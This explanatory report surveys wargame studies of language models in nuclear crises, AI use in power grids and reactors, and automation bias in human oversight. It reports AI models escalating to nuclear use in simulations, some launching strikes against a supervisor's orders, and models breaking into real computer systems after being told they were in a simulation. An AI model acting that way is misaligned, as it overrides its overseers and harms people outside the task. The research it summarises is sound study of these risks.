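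Su and colleagues focus on agreements between states, and suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. The ban might have to cover any autonomous vehicle that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so that states could not evade it by relabelling nuclear systems as conventional. They believe no autonomous nuclear weapon system is in operation yet, so most governments would give up little by agreeing to a ban now. Russia would probably give up more, because it is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Their report also recommends better crisis hotlines, and reviews of whether nuclear safeguards would still work if an AI model failed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for such reviews in every nuclear-armed country.

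A state could also protect dual phenomenology by requiring that satellite and radar data pass through separately built software, and that officers can always see both results before they are combined. It could adopt this rule alone, check its own compliance, and benefit even if its rivals did nothing. Proving compliance to a rival would be much harder, because revealing how a warning system works would also help an enemy deceive it.

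## What do language models do when they command a side in a simulated crisis?

Researchers test language models in wargames because they can't test them in a real nuclear crisis. They give the model a scenario that describes which country it leads or advises and what is at stake. The model picks from a fixed menu of actions, which may range from peace talks to a nuclear strike. In a game with several turns, a program works out the consequences and adds them to the prompt for the next move. The researchers then score how far the chosen actions escalated the conflict. Most repeat each game or question because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

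### Eight invented nations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model lead eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation was named after a colour and had a short history and goals that sometimes clashed with its neighbours'. Every day it could send messages and take up to three other actions from a menu of 27. In the prompt, the researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention a simulation.

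Each nation received points for its actions: −2 for de-escalation such as disarmament, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for using nuclear weapons. A nation that postured twice and took one non-violent escalatory action in a day scored 4 + 4 + 12 = 20. The table shows averages over ten runs of a neutral scenario, in which no attack had taken place before the game began.

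| Model | Average score | Violent actions per run | Nuclear actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

A model can get a high escalation score without using violence. GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat but took no violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons four times in ten runs. All five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks in any scenario. Scores were higher at the end than at the beginning, but most of the increases were small enough that they could be due to chance.

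GPT-4-Base is GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It explained one nuclear attack this way: "We have it! Let's use it." The difference between its behavior and the finished GPT-4's is good evidence that such training restrains a model, at least in this game. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how wars start than about how crises calm down, but did not test this.

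Their study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison, using a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Models and human experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just give the team's decision. The simulated players hardly interacted, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not reproduce the differences between real people. None of the possible actions involved nuclear weapons, so the comparison does not show whether models are more willing than people to use them.

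### Two nuclear powers, 21 games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against each other in a longer and more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

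The menu had 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a hidden number for his analysis, such as 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. To imitate the confusion of war, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher.

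| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 450 or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Level 850 or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, meaning that at least one side reached level 450 or higher. That probably overstates the number of games with a nuclear strike, because it would also count a side that only threatened to destroy cities (levels 850 and 950). The error may be small, since Payne mentions only three occasions when a side threatened cities before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold.

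All-out war occurred three times. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the program's random accidents raised its choices of 950 and 725 to the maximum. Gemini chose it once. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took was to return to their starting positions, which made up 7% of their choices.

GPT-5.2 changed its behavior more than the other models did when a game had a deadline. It reached level 450 in 17% of open-ended games and in all games with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against the other models and won three-quarters of the games with a deadline. Time pressure seems to explain the change, but the deadline games also used different stories, some of which threatened the model's country with destruction. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

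The models' stated reasons were mostly about credibility, opportunities that would soon pass and the consequences of losing. Many of these reasons closely followed the briefing.

| Briefing | Model's stated reason | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Backing down "triggers a cascade of challenges globally" | Claude: accepting the enemy's gains "would trigger cascade effects globally" | Threatened to strike cities |
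| Whoever holds more territory at turn 15 wins everything | GPT-5.2: "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" | Limited nuclear strike |
| "The window for preemptive action is closing rapidly" | Gemini: "The window for preemptive action is closing" | All-out nuclear war |

The briefing in the last row also stated that success required "decisive nuclear action" and that hesitation meant annihilation. Gemini's choice is therefore weak evidence of a general readiness to start a nuclear war, but better evidence that a model may accept an alarming briefing without questioning it, which is a serious fault in an adviser whose briefing could be wrong. In the same scenario, Claude noted on the first turn that the available intelligence had significant gaps, and its first move was to return its forces to their starting positions.

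### Asking for advice 380,000 times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a long game. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to recommend an action to a real country. About half of the scenarios concerned escalation, and in these the model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. The others covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version of every question five times, with the options in random order.

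The eight models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of their answers on escalation, compared with the 40% expected from picking options at random. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended a nuclear attack in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended one. For all eight models, the most common recommendation was not to escalate.

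Models often gave different advice when given the same prompt again. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models, but it also recommended nuclear attacks most often.

Recommendations also varied by country. Across all models, 31% of recommendations for North Korea were nuclear, compared with 10% for the United States in otherwise comparable situations. Jensen and colleagues caution that such differences are not necessarily bias, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. But if American planners used one of these models to play North Korea in an exercise, its assumptions about that country would affect what they learned. Adding sentences that described a threat to national survival and introduced the idea of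 a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect, significantly increasing the nuclear share for three models, by at most eight percentage points.

The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether 8% or 23% is high. The list of options also left out choices such as consulting allies or asking for more information. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "None of the above", and models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled listed options with conditions attached.

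### Can a user turn escalation down?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario from the 2024 game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried two remedies that any user could apply: lowering the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of the model's word choices, and adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

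| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of provoking others | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The de-escalation instruction reduced nuclear actions from about six in ten runs to none. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered the average by only 8%, so telling the model what to think about worked much better than giving it background. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can manage the problem and governments will adopt the models anyway.

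The experiment supports the claim that users can influence escalation, though it covers one small model and ten runs per setting. It gives less support to the policy conclusion. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. If a few dozen words can halve escalation, different words might raise it, and an officer under pressure to show resolve may well write them. A low temperature mainly makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is good.

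### Do the models think it is a game?

A language model may launch missiles in a simulated crisis because it treats the crisis as a game to win. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, deliberately used this framing, telling nine models that they were advising a country in an academic game, that its leaders expected to win and that the enemy could not retaliate. Five of the nine recommended a launch in most runs of every scenario, including one in which their side was already certain to win. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, had refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. For those models, the launch rates show how they behave in a game, and they might have refused a real user.

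Users can't count on models to refuse. Jensen and colleagues asked models about real countries, without mentioning a game, and recorded five refusals in almost 237,000 answers on escalation. The 2024 models also escalated after a prompt told them that the consequences were real, although they may have guessed from a nation called Purple that it was an exercise. Mistaking a real situation for a simulation is dangerous too. In 2026, models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests.

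### How much depends on the menu and the prompt

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, and they got very different results.

| Study | Situation | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Open-ended games against another nuclear power | Reached level 450 in 17% of games |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Reached level 450 in 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Single request for advice to a real country | Recommended a nuclear attack in under 0.01% of answers and a nuclear threat in 15% |
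| Touchent | Board game in English against an enemy that cannot retaliate | Recommended a launch in 100% of runs |

The model was the same, so the situations, rules and instructions must explain most of the difference. The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation, which may also be why no model ever made a concession.

Changes to a prompt that seem irrelevant can affect how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added an instruction to the English prompt to do all the reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese instead, it was 37%. The designers of a military tool would probably not expect an instruction like this to have such a large effect.

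Because of this sensitivity, no single percentage from these experiments can predict what a model would do in a real crisis. It doesn't make the models safe to use, because in a real crisis a model would also be given a prompt, probably an alarming one, and a list of options prepared in advance.

### Command and advice

No state is known to be planning to put a chatbot in command of its forces, and Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Officials want AI to inform decisions, so games in which models make the decisions test the likely uses only indirectly.

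The benchmark tests advice more directly, because it asks models for recommendations. Its results suggest that their advice shows some of the same tendencies in a milder form. Models very rarely recommend nuclear attacks but fairly often recommend nuclear threats. Such threats are dangerous too. In Payne's games, the opponent backed down after only a quarter of nuclear-level actions, which included threats and signals as well as strikes.

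An officer who asks a model once will not see how unstable its advice is. Asking the same question five times would often reveal the inconsistency and take little effort. But none of these experiments gave a model's advice to a human decision-maker, so they do not show how often people would follow it.

### What holds across model generations

Models differ widely from one another, and small changes in the set-up can change their behaviour. This is the most durable finding, and it appears in both the 2024 and the 2026 studies, which used different models and games.

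A tendency to escalate also recurs in games with many turns. The 2024 models did not significantly de-escalate, and the 2026 models made no concessions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues. In that study, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. The tendency is much weaker when models answer single questions, as in the benchmark, where they most often advised against escalation. Long games may encourage escalation because each side reacts to the other, or because the rules reward it.

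How often models choose nuclear weapons varies from study to study. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used them in the 2024 study, while their successors often did in Payne's game and almost never recommended it in the benchmark. The tasks differ, so these figures are not evidence that newer models are more or less cautious. In the 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues ran two generations of OpenAI's models through the same game. GPT-3.5 took 12 nuclear actions in ten neutral runs, and the newer GPT-4 took none. They published their code, so researchers could run each new model through that game to find out whether the improvement has continued.

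## How close is AI to running power grids and nuclear plants?

Machines already make most of the fast decisions on a power grid, but nearly all of these machines follow written rules or solve equations that engineers chose. Machine-learning systems mostly forecast, search documents and advise. They control some buildings and batteries directly, but no transmission operator is publicly known to let one run the high-voltage grid without human approval.

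### From milliseconds to years

| Time available | Task | Who or what decides now | Where learned systems are entering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Disconnect faulty equipment | Protection relays with fixed settings | Research |
| Seconds | Correct the frequency | Automatic control with fixed formulas | Some battery software |
| Minutes | Dispatch (setting each plant's output), switch lines | Optimisation software and control room operators | Forecasts, alarm summaries |
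| Hours to days | Schedule plants and maintenance | Optimisation software and planning staff | Forecasts, reviews of maintenance plans |
| Years | Connect new plants, lines and large customers | Engineers using simulations | Data preparation, faster simulations |

The automatic frequency control in the second row is simple enough to check by hand. Every few seconds, a computer in the control centre calculates the area control error (ACE), which shows how far generation in its area is from where it should be:

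ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is a fixed negative number for each area, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz. If B is −100, exports are 20 MW below schedule and the frequency is 0.02 hertz too low, the ACE is −20 − 20 = −40 MW. The computer then signals power plants to produce about 40 MW more, without a person approving each correction.

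Dispatch also relies heavily on machines. In the large American electricity markets, software calculates the cheapest safe output for every plant about every five minutes. Depending on the market, operators either approve the result (in the loop) or step in when they disagree (on the loop). The software solves a defined mathematical problem, and an engineer can check whether its answer respects the safety limits.

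### What AI decides today

| What the software does | Operator and date | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Searches documents | Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, California, announced 2024 | Read the documents and decide |
| Prepares data for connection studies | Duke Energy, 2026 | Direct the studies and make the final decisions |
| Reviews outages and warns staff | California's grid operator CAISO, pilot announced 2025 | Run the grid |
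| Controls cooling in buildings | Google, 2018 | Set limits and take over if necessary |
| Trades and controls a battery | Neoen's Hornsdale battery, South Australia, by 2020 | Set limits and supervise |
| Controls a wind farm's turbines | No operator identified | |
| Controls the transmission grid | None known without human approval | |

Forecasting is the most routine use of AI in power grids. Utility Dive reports that utilities already use deep learning to forecast demand and weather. A bad forecast can leave a grid short of reserves, but operators notice the error when they see actual demand.

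Duke Energy uses AI agents for a slower task, preparing data for the simulations engineers must run to assess a new plant's effect on the grid before it can connect. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells the agents, says they cut this preparation from about two weeks to hours. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* explains that conventional simulation software still does the calculations.

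CAISO's agents do work closer to that of the control room. They deal with outages, when a line or plant is out of service. One agent writes nightly reports, another answers questions about operating procedures, and a third monitors critical outages and sends alerts. Their developer, OATI, says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that they are live in production. OATI calls some of them "autonomous", but the tasks it lists are analysis, monitoring and advice. An event can start them without a person asking, but that doesn't mean they can switch equipment.

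Several research groups are building AI advisers for operators. In April, EPRI (2026) presented aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and ranks the most urgent ones. Argonne National Laboratory has developed GridMind, a set of language-model agents that run grid analyses and explain the results. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) has a similar assistant, eGridGPT. NLR's presentation on it, *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), identifies the greatest need for help as being in abnormal and emergency operation, where a model has the fewest past examples to learn from.

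Machine learning systems act most freely in batteries and buildings. At Baldy Mesa, a solar and battery project in California, machine learning helps predict when the battery should charge and discharge, according to Smart Energy Decisions' *Five Ways Amazon is Helping Modernize the U.S. Power Grid*. Either a trader or a program could act on those predictions. Tesla's software at Hornsdale goes further and places the battery's market bids itself.

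A simulation by the research organisation RAND gives some idea of the benefits of such control. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) tested AI applications in a model of the power system. RAND later described the test case as a bitterly cold week in Europe, when demand for home heating strained the grid. Software that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Software that moved demand to cheaper hours hardly changed prices, but it improved reserves and prevented sharp swings. AI control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. The 10% saving is probably not typical of a whole year, because software that manages heating has more effect in a week dominated by heating.

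Many buildings running the same software could disrupt the grid together, although one badly controlled building cannot black out a region. If 100,000 homes each switched on a 5-kilowatt heat pump at the same moment, demand would jump by 500 MW, as much as solar and wind output dropped just before the Iberian blackout.

### The case for more automation

Wind and solar output changes with the weather, and millions of small batteries, cars and rooftop panels now also affect the balance of supply and demand. "Grid operators are already stretched to the limit," EPRI's AI director, Jeremy Renshaw, told E&E News. *AI for Transmission Operations and Planning* (Tuohy, 2025) adds that staff have less experience of the new conditions while having more data to manage and more scenarios to consider. Experience matters because operators often rely on recognising situations they have handled before. Retirements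 worsen the lack of experience when the people leaving are those who remember the last emergency.

MISO, which runs the grid in 15 American states and Manitoba, checks about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*. If each of these were a single failure, there would be about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion groups of three. These combinations matter most because large blackouts usually involve several failures, but nobody has time to study them.

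Data centres add to the strain because their demand is growing fast and can change within tens of milliseconds, according to AZoM. No operator can react that quickly, so speed is a reason for automatic controls or rules that limit sudden changes in demand, not for an AI adviser. The other arguments support advice and faster simulation but give little reason to remove the operator.

### A faster way to calculate the grid

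Engineers study a possible failure by calculating the power flow, meaning the voltage at every point of the grid and the power on every line. The accurate method solves a large set of equations by repeated approximation. The industry often uses a faster, simplified version, the DC approximation, which leaves out voltage levels and reactive power. It would have missed the runaway voltage that caused the Iberian blackout.

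A grid foundation model learns to estimate the answer directly. Developers first solve the accurate equations for many grid layouts and demand levels. They then hide some of the values and train the model to fill them in, as Enlit World's *Grid foundational models emerging* describes for an early version. After training, the model needs only one quick calculation for each new case.

The most developed example is GENCO, a single model that IBM Research and its partners released in 2026 (Puech, Mazzonelli et al., 2026). It calculates power flow, finds the cheapest plant settings, and estimates the state of the grid from incomplete measurements. According to Brookhaven, which took part, GENCO calculates power flow up to 30 times faster than the standard accurate method and finds plant settings up to 85 times faster, at a cost within 0.3% of the best solution. The team also tested it on a year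 of operating data from Hydro-Québec's grid, which has 1,200 nodes.

GENCO is fast but less exact. Its power-flow answers violate the power balance at each node about as much as the DC approximation's do, although they also include the voltages that the approximation leaves out. It performs better than the approximation when up to 20 components fail at once. It cannot yet handle a new grid without further training.

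For these reasons, its developers do not offer GENCO as a replacement for real-time tools. They recommend using GENCO to evaluate all the cases first, then automatic checks to flag those that look dangerous or physically inconsistent, and a conventional solver to recalculate the flagged ones. This process can still miss a dangerous case if GENCO's results make it look safe. If 100 out of 10,000 cases are dangerous and the checks catch 99% of them, one is still missed.

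### The Genesis Mission's grid projects

Much of the American money for this research comes from the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. POWER Magazine's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges* lists its targets, which include making decisions on new grid connections up to 100 times faster. On 22 July 2026, the Department of Energy named 278 projects across all fields of science (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). By October the total was 297 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026).

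The largest grid award with a published budget gives Brookhaven and its partners $14.2 million over three years for the next grid foundation model. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* sets a goal of simulating one billion scenarios in 24 hours. At that rate, the 50 million pairs of failures in the example above would take a little over an hour, but the groups of three would take more than five months. The project's leader, Hendrik Hamann, has spoken of speed-ups of up to 1,000-fold, according to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, but the published figures for GENCO are far lower.

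*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) lists EPRI's project, the "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", among the Genesis grid tools. A prototype from 2025 shows what EPRI means by "agentic". An engineer states an objective, and a language model with access to standards, local documents and engineering tools works towards a solution (McGuinness, 2025, *Building a Prototype Agentic Artificial Intelligence Platform for Transmission Planning*). An error in a planning study can harm the grid years later, but engineers have months to find it.

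Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a federal laboratory in Washington state, works closer to real-time operation. In May 2026 it launched a programme called EVE in a simulated control room, where researchers can test AI on emergencies without risking a real grid. In July PNNL (2026) announced that it would test Amazon's AI tools there on cases such as choosing which lines to shut off during a wildfire. The tools combine learned pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of physics to reduce the false answers that language models produce. PNNL engineer Todd Hay said the aim was to provide information "that the human can then use to make an informed decision".

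PNNL also lists "autonomous reconfiguration and controlled islanding" among the programme's more ambitious goals. This means rearranging parts of the grid, or separating them from the rest, without waiting for an operator. Existing systems separate grids by fixed rules, as they did during the Iberian collapse. A learned system might choose a better place to cut, but it could also cut off a healthy area.

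Older results show why researchers start in a simulator. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (CleanTechnica, 2024) describes a study in which PNNL trained an algorithm on real data from the eastern American grid and found its decisions 85% reliable. Newer systems may do much better, but a relay or an operator that was wrong 15% of the time would soon be replaced.

### Training an agent to operate a simulated grid

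The most direct attempt to automate the operator's job uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run public competitions for such agents since 2019. The simulator gives the agent the load on each line, the output of each plant and the positions of the switches. The agent can reconnect a line, rearrange a substation, change a plant's output or do nothing. The simulator then calculates the new flows, moves forward five minutes and returns a score. If too many lines fail, the grid blacks out and the episode ends.

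Training makes the agent favour actions with a high long-term value:

value of an action = score now + γ × expected value of the next state

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future points count, and so how much the agent will give up now to avoid a blackout. Suppose the agent gets 1 point for every step the grid survives, and γ is 0.99, so a healthy grid is worth about 100 points. A line is overloaded, with a 10% risk of a blackout in the next step. Changing the output of some plants would cut the risk to 1% but lose the agent 5 points. Doing nothing is worth 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 100 = 90.1 points, and acting is worth 1 − 5 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 100 = 94.0, so the agent acts. If γ were 0.9, a healthy grid would be worth 10 points. Doing nothing would then score 9.1 and acting 4.9, so the agent would accept the 10% risk.

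The agent also faces too many options to try them all. A substation where ten lines and plants can each connect to either of two conductors has 2⁹ = 512 different arrangements. Two such substations together have 262,144. Developers therefore give the agent a short list of useful actions, which may lack the one needed in an unusual emergency. Many successful entrants also added fixed rules, such as acting only when a line nears its limit and simulating each action before choosing it. Even so, the winning agent in RTE's 2020 competition did not keep the grid running in every test.

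Good results in the simulator also don't guarantee good results on a real grid. The worst part of the Iberian cascade took 21 seconds, so it would fall between two steps of a simulator that advances five minutes at a time. The closest known case to real use is in China, where engineers working with the State Grid company reported in 2020 that they had installed a prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu province. It received data every five minutes and calculated settings to keep voltages within limits. The engineers tested it on snapshots of the real grid, so it is unclear whether it ever controlled equipment by itself.

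### When too many operators have AI

Grid companies and power plants will not all adopt AI at once. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, simulated what happens as it spreads. Their model has two types of operator. Generators choose how much power to produce, and aggregators choose how much demand to serve. Each tries to improve its own payoff, and the model judges the whole system by its welfare:

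welfare = benefit from consumption − cost of generation − penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand

At each step, the program picks one operator at random and lets it change its choice, unless a random network failure has cut it off. The operator is more likely to choose options with higher payoffs, but it can still choose bad ones. For example, if three options have weighted payoffs of 0, −1 and −5, the paper's rule would pick the worst about 0.5% of the time.

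In the main experiment, operators with AI could consider every possible level of production or demand, while those without it could consider only small changes from their present level. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each level of AI adoption.

| AI operators of each type | Result (the best possible welfare is near 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | Slow, steady rise to about −15,000 |
| 3 | Faster rise to about −16,000 |
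| 6, 10 and 12 | Fast rise at first, then a growing number of runs fell towards about −4.5 million |

The proposed cause is that operators with AI could make larger mistakes. When an operator without AI chose badly, its production changed only a little, and the next operator could compensate. An operator with AI could jump to a very different level of production, and the next operator might be the wrong type to correct this, lack the room to do so, or make another mistake. Operators without AI acted as a buffer, so the system became less stable as their share fell.

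RAND's own article instead attributes the result to operators without AI struggling to make sense of the others' unexpected moves, but the model does not include such confusion. The article also mentions "thousands of simulations", while the paper's design implies about 1,400.

The researchers tested three other benefits of AI separately: faster decisions, fewer lost connections and a greater chance of picking the best option. None caused a similar fall. When they limited AI operators to small changes, the system stabilized at about −970,000, which was far better than −4.5 million but much worse than the result with only a few unrestricted AI operators.

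The experiment is better evidence about the effects of wide discretion than about AI. Its AI operators examined more options but had no extra safeguard against a bad one, and a real developer would probably add a check on large moves. The model also leaves out overloaded lines, cascading failures and a central operator who could coordinate a recovery, all of which real grids have. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model that theirs is based on. The result is most relevant to batteries and flexible demand, where many owners act independently. It would be easy there to limit how far each device may move in one step.

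### Nuclear plants

Nuclear plants use AI mainly for paperwork and maintenance. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that staff at its Diablo Canyon plant would use a language-model tool to search the plant's technical documents. Other American plants have used machine learning to sort the thousands of reports that staff file about equipment problems. A sorting tool like this can contribute to an accident by missing an important report, but it cannot move a control rod. The automatic systems that shut a reactor down follow fixed logic.

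The largest Genesis project in the July round is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to deliver nuclear facilities faster and more safely and to cut their operating costs. Ten of the programme's 26 challenges concern nuclear systems, and their targets include halving the time it takes to deploy a plant. Most of that time goes into design, licensing and construction, stages in which AI would not be operating a reactor.

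Autonomous operation of nuclear reactors is still a research goal, and no commercial power reactor is publicly known to run under a controller trained by machine learning. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lists a Genesis project on "Autonomous Operations in Small Modular Reactors and Microreactors" and another on reactors cooled by molten salt. Both would use a digital twin, a simulation updated with sensor data from the plant. The software could compare the twin with the reactor, detect differences and adjust the controls.

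The main reason to automate small reactors is the cost of staff. Suppose two operators must be on duty at all times, which takes about ten employees at $150,000 a year each. A 1,000-megawatt plant running 90% of the time would spend about $0.19 per megawatt-hour on them. A 5-megawatt microreactor would spend about $38, which is roughly what electricity often sells for on American wholesale markets. Microreactors may therefore be affordable only if one crew can supervise several of them remotely, or if they need almost no supervision.

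Small reactors also contain less fuel and produce less heat after shutdown, and many designs cool themselves without pumps. A controller's mistake might then lose a day's output without harming anyone, provided that a separate system with fixed rules can always shut the reactor down. Remote operation adds a different risk, because a crew that supervises ten reactors over one network could lose contact with all ten at once, and an attacker who took over the control centre could reach every reactor.

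## Does a human who must approve each decision keep control?

Armed forces, nuclear-armed governments and grid operators mostly respond to the fear of machine control by promising that a person will approve each important decision. That person can refuse, but won't necessarily do so when the machine is wrong. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been measuring how often people refuse in such cases.

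*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that overseers are effective only if they can change the outcome, know enough about the situation, can govern their own behaviour and intend to do the job properly. A right to refuse decisions meets only the first of these conditions.

### How approval becomes a formality

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who tested pilots in simulated flights, say people use the machine's cues as a shortcut instead of searching for information.

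Attention also drifts when a machine is nearly always right. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a Volvo experiment in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road. Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

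People lose skills they stop using. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, followed doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI for some colonoscopies. After the change, the doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they did without AI, down from 28% before. Something else may have changed at the clinics in those months, but the drop is large. A grid operator who has only approved switching plans for five years may struggle to write one when the software fails.

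Time pressure makes people more likely to follow an AI when it is wrong. The opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes an experiment at the Wharton business school in which users followed an AI assistant about three-quarters of the time when it was wrong. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would do so. With tripled odds, someone who would otherwise follow the wrong advice 50% of the time would follow it about 75% of the time.

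Dependence on information that a machine has already filtered is the hardest problem to notice. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to act on it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot details of the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynetnews) adds that the analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were in the air and an armed team was getting ready to board when officials looked into where the report had come from.

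People stopped the operation, so the case can support the argument for human control. But they caught the mistake by examining the source, after everyone who had handled the report earlier had trusted its format. The account comes from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon did not comment. One official told CNN that similar errors had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming specialist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, that bad intelligence officers always failed to question their data. She said AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

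### Students in a simulated cockpit

The classic experiments on automation bias come from a research programme for NASA. Skitka, in *Automation*, describes one in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights on a computer. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced each event and indicated which button to press.

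The aid was designed to be wrong in 12 of 100 cases. It did not report six real events and gave six false instructions. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 cases in which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
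| Total | 88.7 | 83.7 |

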